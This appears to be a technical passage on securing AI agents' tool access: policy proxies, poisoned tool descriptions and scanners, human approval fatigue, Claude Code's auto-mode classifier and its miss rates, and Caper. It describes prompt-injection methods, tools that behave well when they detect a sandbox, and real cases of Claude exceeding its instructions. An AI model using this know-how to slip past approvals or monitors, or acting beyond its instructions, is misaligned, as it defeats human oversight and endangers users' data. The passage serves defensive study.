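| Scanner | The text of the definition | Does the text match a suspicious pattern? | Pass or flag |

An allowlist permits only the tools that people have already approved. If the invoicing company adds `delete_invoices`, the host withholds the new tool until someone adds it to the list. This is safe but laborious, because a company with 50 agents and 40 tools would have 2,000 combinations to consider.

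### Policies over attributes

A policy replaces those separate entries with general conditions. Security specialists call this attribute-based access control. A simple policy for the invoicing assistant might be:

```python
def permitted(user, agent, tool):
    return (
        tool.domain in agent.allowed_domains
        and (tool.effect == "read" or user.role == "manager")
    )
```

If a clerk's assistant may use tools in the domain "invoices", it receives `list_invoices` and `get_invoice` but not `export_invoices`. A newly hired clerk's assistant gets the same tools without a new decision. But a new tool can also get through without a decision. Once `delete_invoices` has the right tags, every manager's assistant receives it, even if nobody has read its description.

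*Prompts Don't Protect* builds such a policy into a proxy between the agent and its tools. Each tool has one or more tags, such as "payments" or "analytics". The agent presents a signed token that states its role, and a policy file lists the tags each role may use. The proxy returns a tool if at least one tag matches:

tags(*t*) ∩ allowed(*a*) ≠ ∅

Under this rule, an analytics agent would receive a tool tagged both "analytics" and "payments". A stricter policy would require the agent's role to cover all of the tool's tags:

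tags(*t*) ⊆ allowed(*a*)

The proxy applies the same rule again when the model calls a tool. In a test on a single machine, the proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to produce a filtered list.

### Permissions in the prompt compared with filtering

Listing the permitted tools in the prompt would be simpler than running a proxy. In the paper's 200-task comparison, the model had between 71 and 182 tools from a registry of 507 in its context unless the proxy filtered them. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool:

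| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The paper's abstract attributes the 48% to 68% range to models told not to use the forbidden tools, but its results show those models had no guidance. The list in the prompt helped two of the models a lot. It was least effective for Claude Haiku 4.5 when the user falsely claimed special authority, for instance by posing as a senior executive. The model then chose a forbidden tool in 22% of cases, down from 96% without the list.

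These rates probably overstate the danger for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the test forced the models to call a tool every time. In a separate experiment, the models could decline to call a tool, and none of the 100 requests could be satisfied with the permitted tools. With those tools listed in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call for 99% of the requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The requests differed from those in the main test, so the results aren't directly comparable. The paper also tried only one wording of the prompt, and none of the three models is among the strongest available in 2026.

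The 0% in the last column follows from the design and would hold for any model. The model can't select a forbidden tool from a list that omits it, and if it invents or remembers the tool's name, the second check blocks the call. This guarantee depends on the tags being correct, the tokens being trustworthy and there being no route around the proxy.

Filtering can also affect ordinary work. On 140 harmless requests that the agent had permission to carry out, switching from the list in the prompt to filtering raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy never blocked a permitted call, so *Prompts Don't Protect* attributes these differences to the change in the tools each model could see. A company should test its own model with the filtered list before relying on it.

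### Misuse of permitted tools

A manager's assistant might have permission to use both `export_invoices` and `send_mail`. If it exports the archive and mails the link to a stranger, it has used no forbidden tool, so the proxy's violation rate is still 0%.

The proxy also doesn't protect against poisoned descriptions of permitted tools. The paper excludes malicious descriptions in the registry from its threat model, along with cases where one agent delegates work to another with broader permissions. The policy can still limit the damage from a poisoned description, because the model can only misuse tools it has permission to call.

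One way to reduce misuse is to include the user's current request in the policy. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose a gateway that turns each request into a short-lived certificate, a record of the kinds of action the request justifies and the data they may affect. The gateway removes tools that the certificate doesn't cover and later checks each proposed call against it. The certificate can only narrow the company's existing policy:

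*P*<sub>session</sub>(*u*) ⪯ *P*<sub>static</sub>(*a*)

Here *u* is the user's request, *a* is the agent's application, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". If a manager asks the assistant to summarise this month's invoices, the certificate covers reading but not exporting them, so the gateway hides `export_invoices`. The gateway writes certificates only from the user's messages, so an instruction inside an invoice or a tool's description can't add to what the certificate permits.

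Some tasks need more than one certificate. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to find duplicate invoices and delete the one she picks. The first certificate would allow the assistant to search and show the results. The gateway would issue a second one for the deletion only after she chose an invoice.

The weak point is the step that turns a sentence into a certificate. With prepared reference certificates, the gateway eliminated the unsafe exposures and calls that Zhu and Wang measured. When they ran the whole system with real models, no unsafe action was completed, but the gateway accepted unjustified actions as drafts at rates of 9% to 27%. They could eliminate these drafts only by making the system much less useful. Most of the tasks were synthetic, so the rates in a real company could be quite different.

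Request-based filtering also has to happen later than ordinary discovery-time approval, because the host needs the user's request first. It can raise costs too if the tool list changes with every request, because the host then loses some of the savings from prompt caching. Under the Model Context Protocol, servers should return tools in a stable order partly so that model suppliers can reuse a cached prompt.

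### Why a supplier's hints can't settle trust

A policy is only as good as its attributes. A company can tag tools itself, but someone then has to examine each new tool. The supplier's annotations are a tempting shortcut, since they arrive with the definition. MCP has four behaviour hints:

| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
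| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties or systems? | Yes |

Under the protocol's cautious defaults, a client should treat a tool with no hints as potentially destructive, but LangChain's example treats a tool with no destructive mark as harmless. Clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults, according to Model Context Protocol's March post on annotations.

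Cautious defaults don't help if the supplier sets a false value. A dishonest invoicing company could offer `delete_invoices` with this annotation:

```json
{ "readOnlyHint": true }
```

A policy that exposes all read-only tools would also expose a tool falsely labelled read-only. A dishonest supplier has at least as much reason as an honest one to claim that a tool is read-only, so the claim shouldn't increase the host's trust in the supplier. The host needs another basis for trust, such as a contract or an inspection of the code.

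The protocol's designers argued about this from the start. According to Model Context Protocol, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant in the review, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The specification's rule on untrusted annotations was a compromise. The documentation for the protocol's C# software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is stricter and says clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

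A host could reasonably make one exception and accept hints that add a safeguard. If an unknown supplier marks `export_invoices` as destructive, the host can require approval for each call. If the mark is false, the only harm is unnecessary approval prompts. The host should ignore any hint from the same supplier that would remove a safeguard.

Hints are more useful when the company runs the server itself. The host can then combine them with other information in rules about the whole session. One example from Model Context Protocol is a rule that blocks tools that reach outside systems once the agent has accessed private data. This rule addresses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta, in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. An attacker who controls the content can then try to make the agent send the data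 out. The invoicing assistant can read invoices and send mail, so it has all three as soon as someone connects the outside server, whose tool definitions are untrusted content in the model's context.

Few products used the hints in these ways when the post appeared in March 2026. No MCP client let users filter tools by their annotations or showed the annotations in approval prompts. Most clients treated installation as the sign of trust. The closest working example was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

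### Scanning the text of a definition

A scanner examines the text that the model would read, so it doesn't depend on the supplier's hints. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple one that flags instruction-like phrases in descriptions (such as a command followed by a tool name or web address), encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. These checks use fixed text patterns, so the scanner doesn't need a language model.

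They ran it on the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios, and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten servers. They counted a scenario as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions:

| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instruction-like phrases | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 6 of 125 (4.8%) |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 (0.8%) |
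| Length over 500 characters | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 3 of 125 (2.4%) |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The first check caught everything the scanner caught. The check for encoded text failed because the attacks used an encoding it didn't recognise. In some of the other 25 scenarios, the malicious text was outside the description, for instance in a tool's results. In the rest, it took a form the patterns didn't cover, such as a statement of company policy, a sentence in another language or invisible characters.

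If the scanner stopped 20 of the 45 scenarios and all scenarios were equally effective, the overall attack success rate would fall from 22.9% to

22.9% × 25/45 = 12.7%

However, the scanner missed some of the most effective attacks. Attacks that combined another language with a false claim of authority succeeded in 66.0% of cases without a scanner, and at least some of the foreign-language scenarios escaped detection. Parameter binding also escaped detection, and its 51.9% success rate was the highest of any attack class in the study's main breakdown. The invisible-character attacks that the scanner missed, by contrast, had never worked on any model. The share of scenarios rejected is therefore a poor measure of the harm prevented. A supplier who knows the patterns can also reword a description until it passes.

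### How many flags would be false alarms

The scanner's usefulness also depends on how rare malicious definitions are. Suppose that 1 definition in 1,000 is malicious. This figure is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measurement. A marketplace that scanned 1,000 definitions could then expect:

- malicious definitions flagged: 1 × 20/45 = 0.44
- harmless definitions flagged: 999 × 9/125 = 71.9

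Only about 1 flag in 163 would point to a real attack. In general, if *π* is the share of definitions that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the scanner flags and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, the chance that a flagged definition is malicious is

*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The result changes a great deal with the assumed share:

| Assumed share of malicious definitions | Chance that a flagged definition is malicious |
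|---|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 40.7% |

A pass isn't very informative either. If 1 in 1,000 definitions is malicious, about 1 in 1,700 of those that pass will be. Automatically approving every definition that passes would therefore be only a little safer than approving everything.

The calculation is rough. With only 125 harmless descriptions, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 13%, or roughly 40 to 130 false alarms per 1,000 definitions. That range may be too narrow, because descriptions from the same server tend to resemble each other. The study also used different units for the two rates, counting attacks by scenario and false alarms by description.

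False alarms are a bigger problem for a marketplace than for one user. Scanning an assistant's 40 harmless tools would produce about three false alarms, which someone could check in a few minutes. If the host also stores hashes of the tool definitions, it only has to scan new or changed ones.

Better rules could help too. Six of the nine false alarms occurred because a description mentioned another tool on the same server, for example to recommend it for a different file type. The scanner could ignore such references, but it might then miss a description that steers the model into sending data to one of a malicious server's own tools. The model sent data to such a tool in about half of the successful attacks in the main study.

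### Writing the description from the code

Some misleading descriptions contain no instructions for a scanner to find. A supplier can call its tool the best or most reliable so that the model chooses it over a competitor's. Ye and colleagues give a real example of two servers that look up programming documentation. One has a much more promotional description, and a model may choose it even when the user has asked for the other.

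Their system, TRUSTDESC, discards the supplier's description and writes a new one from the tool's code, in three stages:

1. It finds the function that runs when the model calls the tool and traces the other functions it uses. A language model then removes code that this tool can never reach. For example, one tool for finding research papers shares its code with others that can filter by year, but it never uses the filter itself. Without this step, the new description might promise a feature that the tool lacks.
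2. A language model writes a summary, a list of functions and an input schema from the remaining code, so the supplier's text in the old schema disappears too. Because a supplier could hide misleading text in the code as well, TRUSTDESC first deletes the programmers' comments, cuts names to 20 characters and removes promotional words from them.
3. It turns the claims in the new description into small tasks and has an agent run them. Another model judges the results, and TRUSTDESC removes or corrects claims that fail. In one case, the draft said that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The test produced an error, so TRUSTDESC corrected the description.

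Ye and colleagues tested the system on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones, a gain of 3.6 percentage points (the paper reports the relative gain, 4.3%). The researchers wrote half of the tasks from the new descriptions, which may have slightly favoured the new versions. But the result suggests that a host can replace suppliers' descriptions without making tools harder to use. Producing a new description with the cheapest commercial model tested cost 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds.

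The evidence on security is thinner. The researchers compared the new descriptions with seven published attacks and found none of the attacks' malicious or misleading wording, but they did not run the attacks against an agent. In another test, an automated attacker spent 15 rounds renaming functions and variables in 12 tools to make each one more attractive than an otherwise identical copy. The agent chose the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The rate showed no upward trend, but a real attacker could keep the names from the best round.

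TRUSTDESC also assumes that the code isn't malicious. This is a significant limitation because its third stage tests the tool by running it, possibly before anyone has approved it. A host that adopts the method should run these tests in a sandbox, with invented data and no real credentials.

The biggest obstacle is access to the code. Ye and colleagues sampled 20 servers for their tests and had to drop eight that were remote or required a paid account. Their system excludes remote tools because outsiders cannot verify what code those tools run. The invoicing company could publish its source code and still run a different program on its own computers. A host that wrote its own description of `export_invoices` would still have to rely on what the company says the tool does.

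## Deciding by hand: how people answer approval requests

When rules and scanners can't determine whether to allow something, an agent's software usually asks the user. Most research on how people answer concerns coding agents, which ask permission to run commands and edit files. These requests occur when a tool is called, so the findings apply only indirectly to approval at discovery time.

### Approval in reports of damaged files

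In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

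User approval was among the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the action ran under automatic approval. In 31, including six of those 80, the request gave the user too little information to make a real decision. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

These figures can't be used as rates of harm, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble. A user who stops a bad command has little reason to file a report, so the collection leaves out most of the cases in which approval worked. It also includes 83 reports of a weakness with no demonstrated harm. Still, the reports show that approval can fail when people stop reading the requests, or when they read them but can't tell what will happen.

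### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers:

| How they handle requests | Share |
|---|---:|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
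| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think this is an underestimate. One interviewee complained that approval defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Respondents paid more attention when they saw a risk. About three quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests.

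Almost all participants (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. That makes sense for files on their own computer, but not for an outside company's tools, because even a read request to those tools can leak data.

The second study, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet, external APIs or connected tools, which would include a call to the invoicing company's server.

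Developers who reviewed code closely weren't much more careful about approving actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap small enough to be chance. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make people more careful either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly.

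Both studies relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and neither sample represents developers in general. People probably also overestimate how well they supervise. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding.

### What users do in practice

Usage records don't rely on people's descriptions of their own behavior. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They may think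 harder about larger, rarer decisions, although they can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

Many users have stopped answering some or all approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% have used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic usage study reposted by The Greek Courier, found that experienced users increasingly let Claude run without any manual approval. Part of this trend may come from people gradually changing a default that never suited them.

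Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite the same usage records as evidence that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. These users seem to replace approval in advance with watching and stepping in. This can work well for code edits, which a developer can undo, but it is too late to interrupt an assistant once it has mailed an invoice to a stranger.

#### An experiment with dangerous commands

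Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after answering many similar requests. But fatigue can't fully explain the result, because most testers failed to reject the command even early on.

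The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result while arguing to replace manual approval. The true rate for developers protecting their own data may well be higher, but it would have to be several times higher for manual approval to be reliable.

### Two hundred requests a day, or sixty once

Discovery-time approval could reduce the number of requests enormously. Take a purely illustrative case, an assistant with 60 tools that makes 200 calls a day. Assume that suppliers change each definition four times a year:

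| Period | Requests if every call needs approval | Requests if every definition needs approval |
|---|---:|---:|
| First day | Up to 200 | 60 |
| A later day with no changed definitions | Up to 200 | 0 |
| First year (250 working days) | Up to 50,000 | 300 |

The time savings come more slowly. If each call takes five seconds to approve, 200 calls take about 17 minutes a day. If reading a definition properly takes ten minutes, the first 60 take ten hours, about as much time as approving calls for 36 days. The two kinds of approval can also be used together, as in Maria's grant.

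Fewer requests don't make each decision easier. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of respondents were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. Whether a request fits the task is one of the most useful clues a reviewer has. That clue is missing at discovery, when Maria has to imagine every task for which a model might use `export_invoices`.

People may also avoid making such decisions in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Yan compared approval of each action, automated review by a model, and rules written by the participants. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act, and then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. If reviewers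 of tool definitions did the same, they would approve nearly everything with the condition "ask each time", and the 200 daily requests would return.

On the other hand, reviewing a tool definition can wait because no half-finished task depends on the answer, and a company can assign the review to someone who knows what a poisoned description looks like. We don't know whether that person would catch most poisoned descriptions. We can't estimate the rejection rate *r* from the experiment with dangerous commands, because spotting a bad command in the middle of other work is a different task from reading a definition at leisure.

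### Asking less often and showing more

A sandbox can reduce the number of call-time requests. If a command can reach only the project's own files, the agent can run it without asking, and the user has to decide only when a command would reach beyond them. Salerno and colleagues found that 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

The drawback of a sandbox is maintenance. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox didn't suit the work, for instance because it blocked a project's tests. Some products then ask to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and users who tire of these requests turn the sandbox off. A sandbox would also prevent few requests in the invoicing example, because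 every call goes to the company's remote server, which is outside the sandbox.

Another approach is to group actions by risk and ask the user only about the serious ones. People already focus on these actions. Salerno and colleagues suggest that requests should also show whether the user can undo the action. They based this on what practitioners told them and did not test whether such requests lead to better decisions. Someone other than an untrusted supplier must also assign the risk levels.

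YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, moves most of the review to the end of the task. It holds back the agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together, and requires advance approval only for sensitive access, such as reading a private key. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user interactions than the ordinary set-up and matched its 99% success rate. But it can't recall an email or a secret that has already left the computer.

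Showing what changed may help with requests that remain. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which mark the differences between two versions of a file, less often approved four types of action without close review. These included destructive commands and access to secrets. The study can't show that diffs caused the extra care, since careful people may both inspect diffs and review actions closely. When a tool definition changes, a diff would let the reviewer judge only the change, which is easier than judging the whole tool again.

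### Classifiers that answer for the user

Claude Code's auto mode goes further and lets a model answer most requests. Anthropic describes three levels:

1. File reads, searches and anything covered by the user's narrower permission rules run immediately.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them later.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside tools, goes to a classifier. A fast first check either allows the action or flags it, and a slower check with written reasoning then decides the flagged cases.

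After a block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, return the decision to the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of tools, so neither text on a malicious web page nor the agent's own justifications can influence it directly. If a poisoned tool description redirected `send_mail` to a stranger's address, the classifier could detect that the user had never mentioned that address. Like any call-time control, it would leave the poisoned description in the agent's context.

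Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a piece of work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

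In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both approvals would have blocked 943. This result gives little reason to keep a tired human as a second check. It is weaker evidence about careful experts, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

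Other results from Anthropic are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks or habits. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant malicious instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without the extra safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the Trajectory Labs test shows little about what the classifier adds.

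#### Whether anyone uses risk-based screening

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve actions while the agent ran. The paper describes risk-adaptive screening, which gives more dangerous actions more scrutiny, as an academic idea with "zero production adoption".

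That claim was already doubtful in April. Gaugr's *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) dates the release of auto mode to 24 March, although Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a research preview, available at first only on the Team plan. The claim is now out of date, because auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, and Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps in October. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable automatic reviewer.

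Wang, Li and Tian also wrote that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. This is no longer true either, because in auto mode an action that the classifier allows runs without any person seeing it. But the classifier's mistakes about consent support their underlying argument that a model can't reliably infer what a user wants from an imprecise request.

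### Letting the approver see what a command does

A classifier has the same difficulty as a person in judging a request that doesn't reveal its effects. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but if someone has altered the project's build file, it can delete the source code.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose Caper, a system that runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper copies the state of the agent's container, runs the command there without network access, and records which files the command reads or changes and which connections it attempts. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. Caper then either keeps the result or restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

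The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 development tasks that could cause harm such as a leaked password. The second set has 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking a twin is always a mistake. The table includes auto mode, the existing system with the lowest harm rate on SABER:

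| Approver | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden behaviour | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The agent in these runs was GLM-5.3-Flash, and auto mode used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier instead of Anthropic's model, so the figures don't measure the product Anthropic's customers use. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same agent, approver model and surrounding software.

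Stricter judgment didn't make up for the missing information. When Caper's approver read the whole conversation but received no report of effects, harm on the second set was 17.6%, and the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them. Removing only the display of changed file contents raised harm from 7.8% to 13.7%, which supports showing approvers what changed in files, at least when the approver is a model. The researchers didn't test whether the report would also help people decide better.

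Caper covers only shell commands, and it wasn't tested against attackers who adapt to it, for instance by making a tool behave well when it detects the sandbox. It also can't undo effects outside the container, so a trial run of `export_invoices` would either fail for lack of a network connection or carry out a real export on the invoicing company's computers.

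## Building approval into the framework or adding it outside

Rules, people or classifiers can decide whether to trust a tool, but software has to enforce the decision. That software can be part of the framework's core, optional middleware that the developer adds to the agent's loop, or a gateway between the client and its servers. The protocol could also require every host to enforce the decision.

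The invoicing assistant, with its three outside tools and its own `send_mail`, shows what difference the location makes:

| Location | What it receives | What escapes it | Who can switch it off | What happens if it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework core | All four definitions, the server's address and every call | Code that contacts the invoicing company without the framework, and tools that a model supplier hosts | The application's developer | The framework can withhold the tools, because it also builds the request to the model |
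| Optional middleware | Whatever the framework passes to it, often only the calls | Tools that the developer forgot to list, and calls that skip the component | The application's developer, by leaving it out | Depends on the framework |
| Gateway | The three invoice definitions and the calls to those tools | `send_mail`, and any direct connection to the server | The gateway's administrator | The invoice tools become unavailable |
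| Protocol rule | Nothing, because a rule isn't a running program | Tools that don't use MCP, and hosts that ignore the rule | Anyone who writes a host | Possibly nobody notices |

Middleware can fail in ways that developers wouldn't expect. CrewAI lets developers attach a function, called a hook, that runs before each tool call. The hook can block a call by raising a `HookAborted` exception, but CrewAI ignores any other exception and lets the call go ahead. If the approval code for `export_invoices` crashes because the database of grants is down, CrewAI still runs the export. Arcjet's *CrewAI security guide* warns that code which calls a tool's `run()` method directly bypasses the hook, so developers have to protect those calls separately.

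A system can also handle failures safely but still have a permissive default. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes controls built into the GitLab development platform. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent receives no tools. But if nobody has written a rule for a tool, GitLab always allows it. A safe design needs a cautious default both when the check fails and when no rule exists.

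Shaikh and Montaruli recommend that the protocol have clients pin tool definitions and have each definition label which text is description and which is instruction. Pinning would help because the client does it, not the supplier. The labels have the same weakness as the supplier's annotations, since a malicious supplier could label a hidden instruction as description.

### A primitive in the core

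A framework primitive is a function in the framework's core that every tool passes through by default. For approval, it could look like this in simplified Python:

```python
def build_agent(name, model, own_tools, servers, decide=None):
    exposed = list(own_tools)
    for server in servers:
        if decide is None:
            raise ApprovalNotConfigured(server.address)
        for found in discover(server):      # returns FoundTool objects
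            exposed += admit(found, name, decide)
    return Agent(model, exposed)            # refuses any FoundTool

def admit(found, name, decide):
    try:
        grant = decide(found, name)
    except Exception:
        return []                           # a crash is not an approval
    if grant is None or not grant.covers(found, name):
        return []
    return [ApprovedTool(found, grant)]
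```

`discover` fetches the server's definitions and returns each one as a `FoundTool`, which the framework does not pass to the model. The developer supplies `decide`, which might look up stored grants, ask Maria or apply a company policy. The framework creates an `ApprovedTool`, which the model may receive, only if `decide` returns a grant that covers this definition and this agent.

Suppose grants exist for the three invoice tools and the invoicing company adds `delete_invoices`. `discover` now returns four tools, `decide` returns three grants, and the model receives the three approved definitions along with `send_mail`. `delete_invoices` stays hidden until someone approves it. `send_mail` needs no grant because the developer wrote it and passed it in as one of the application's own tools. The framework has to run `admit` every time it fetches the list.

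If the developer supplies no `decide` function, `build_agent` stops with an error that gives the server's address. Leaving out the tools and continuing would be equally safe, but the developer would then have an assistant that can't find any invoices, with no sign of the reason.

An `ApprovedTool` keeps its grant and the server's address, so the framework can check the grant again before each call, and an approval prompt can show who supplies the tool.

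A developer can still defeat this design by writing a `decide` function that approves everything, or by copying the supplier's description into a tool that the application defines itself. No library can prevent this, because the developer controls the code around it. But unlike a forgotten check, a function that approves everything appears in the code, where a colleague or an automated search can find it.

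#### Arguments against enforcement in a library

The documentation of mcp-methods, a library for building MCP servers, argues against central enforcement. Its configuration files have a `trust` section in which an operator can permit or forbid certain kinds of code. The library reads these settings but leaves enforcement to the program that uses it. mcp-methods' *The Trust Pattern* gives three reasons:

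- A library runs inside someone else's program, so it has no separate process from which to refuse anything.
- The program, not the library, loads the code in question, and only the program knows what the setting means.
- The library's developers can add new settings without coordinating each change with every program.

The same page admits the cost. If a program forgets the check, the operator's "false" has no effect.

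The point about meaning is much weaker for an agent framework, because the framework itself puts tool definitions into the model's context and so would be enforcing a rule about its own action. The lack of a separate process is a more serious problem, at least for some agents. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) assume that a compromised agent can manipulate any approval code in its own process. They did not measure this, and they have built a competing gateway. The assumption is realistic for a coding agent that can run any command on the computer where its grants are stored. The invoicing assistant can only call its four tools, so its model has no obvious way to alter the approval code.

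### The same rule in a gateway

A gateway can apply the rule to the messages that pass through it. Here `may_expose` is the check of a definition's hash and grant from the section on approval records, and `may_call` is a similar check for calls:

```python
def on_tools_list(reply, agent, server):
    reply.tools = [d for d in reply.tools
                   if may_expose(d, agent, server, now())]
    return reply

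def on_tools_call(request, agent, server):
    if not may_call(request, agent, server, now()):
        return error("Not approved")
    return forward(request, server)
```

The invoicing server sends four tool definitions, and the gateway passes on all but `delete_invoices`. If the model proposes a call to `delete_invoices` anyway, the gateway returns an error and doesn't forward the call to the server. If either function crashes, the request should end rather than let the message through unchecked.

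The check on calls also covers the time after a grant ends. Suppose the client received the list at 9:00 with a five-minute time limit, and Maria revokes the grant for `export_invoices` at 9:02. The model may still have the definition until 9:05 or later. The gateway can refuse calls from 9:02, but it can't remove text already in the model's context. It could shorten the delay by lowering the time limit in the replies it passes on.

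`send_mail` bypasses the gateway because the framework runs it as an ordinary function within the same program, with no `tools/list` or `tools/call` message to intercept. If the assistant exports the archive and mails the link to a stranger, the gateway receives only the export call, which is permitted. The company could route mail calls through the gateway by putting the function behind its own MCP server, but it would then have to run and secure another server for a function it wrote itself.

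A proxy between the framework and the model covers more tool definitions. LiteLLM, which relays requests to model suppliers, can pass the tool definitions in a request to outside checking software before the model receives them. These include definitions of the framework's own tools, such as `send_mail`, because the framework has to describe those to the model too. LiteLLM doesn't include the definitions when it submits the model's answer for checking, so the checking software has to store them to compare a call with its definition.

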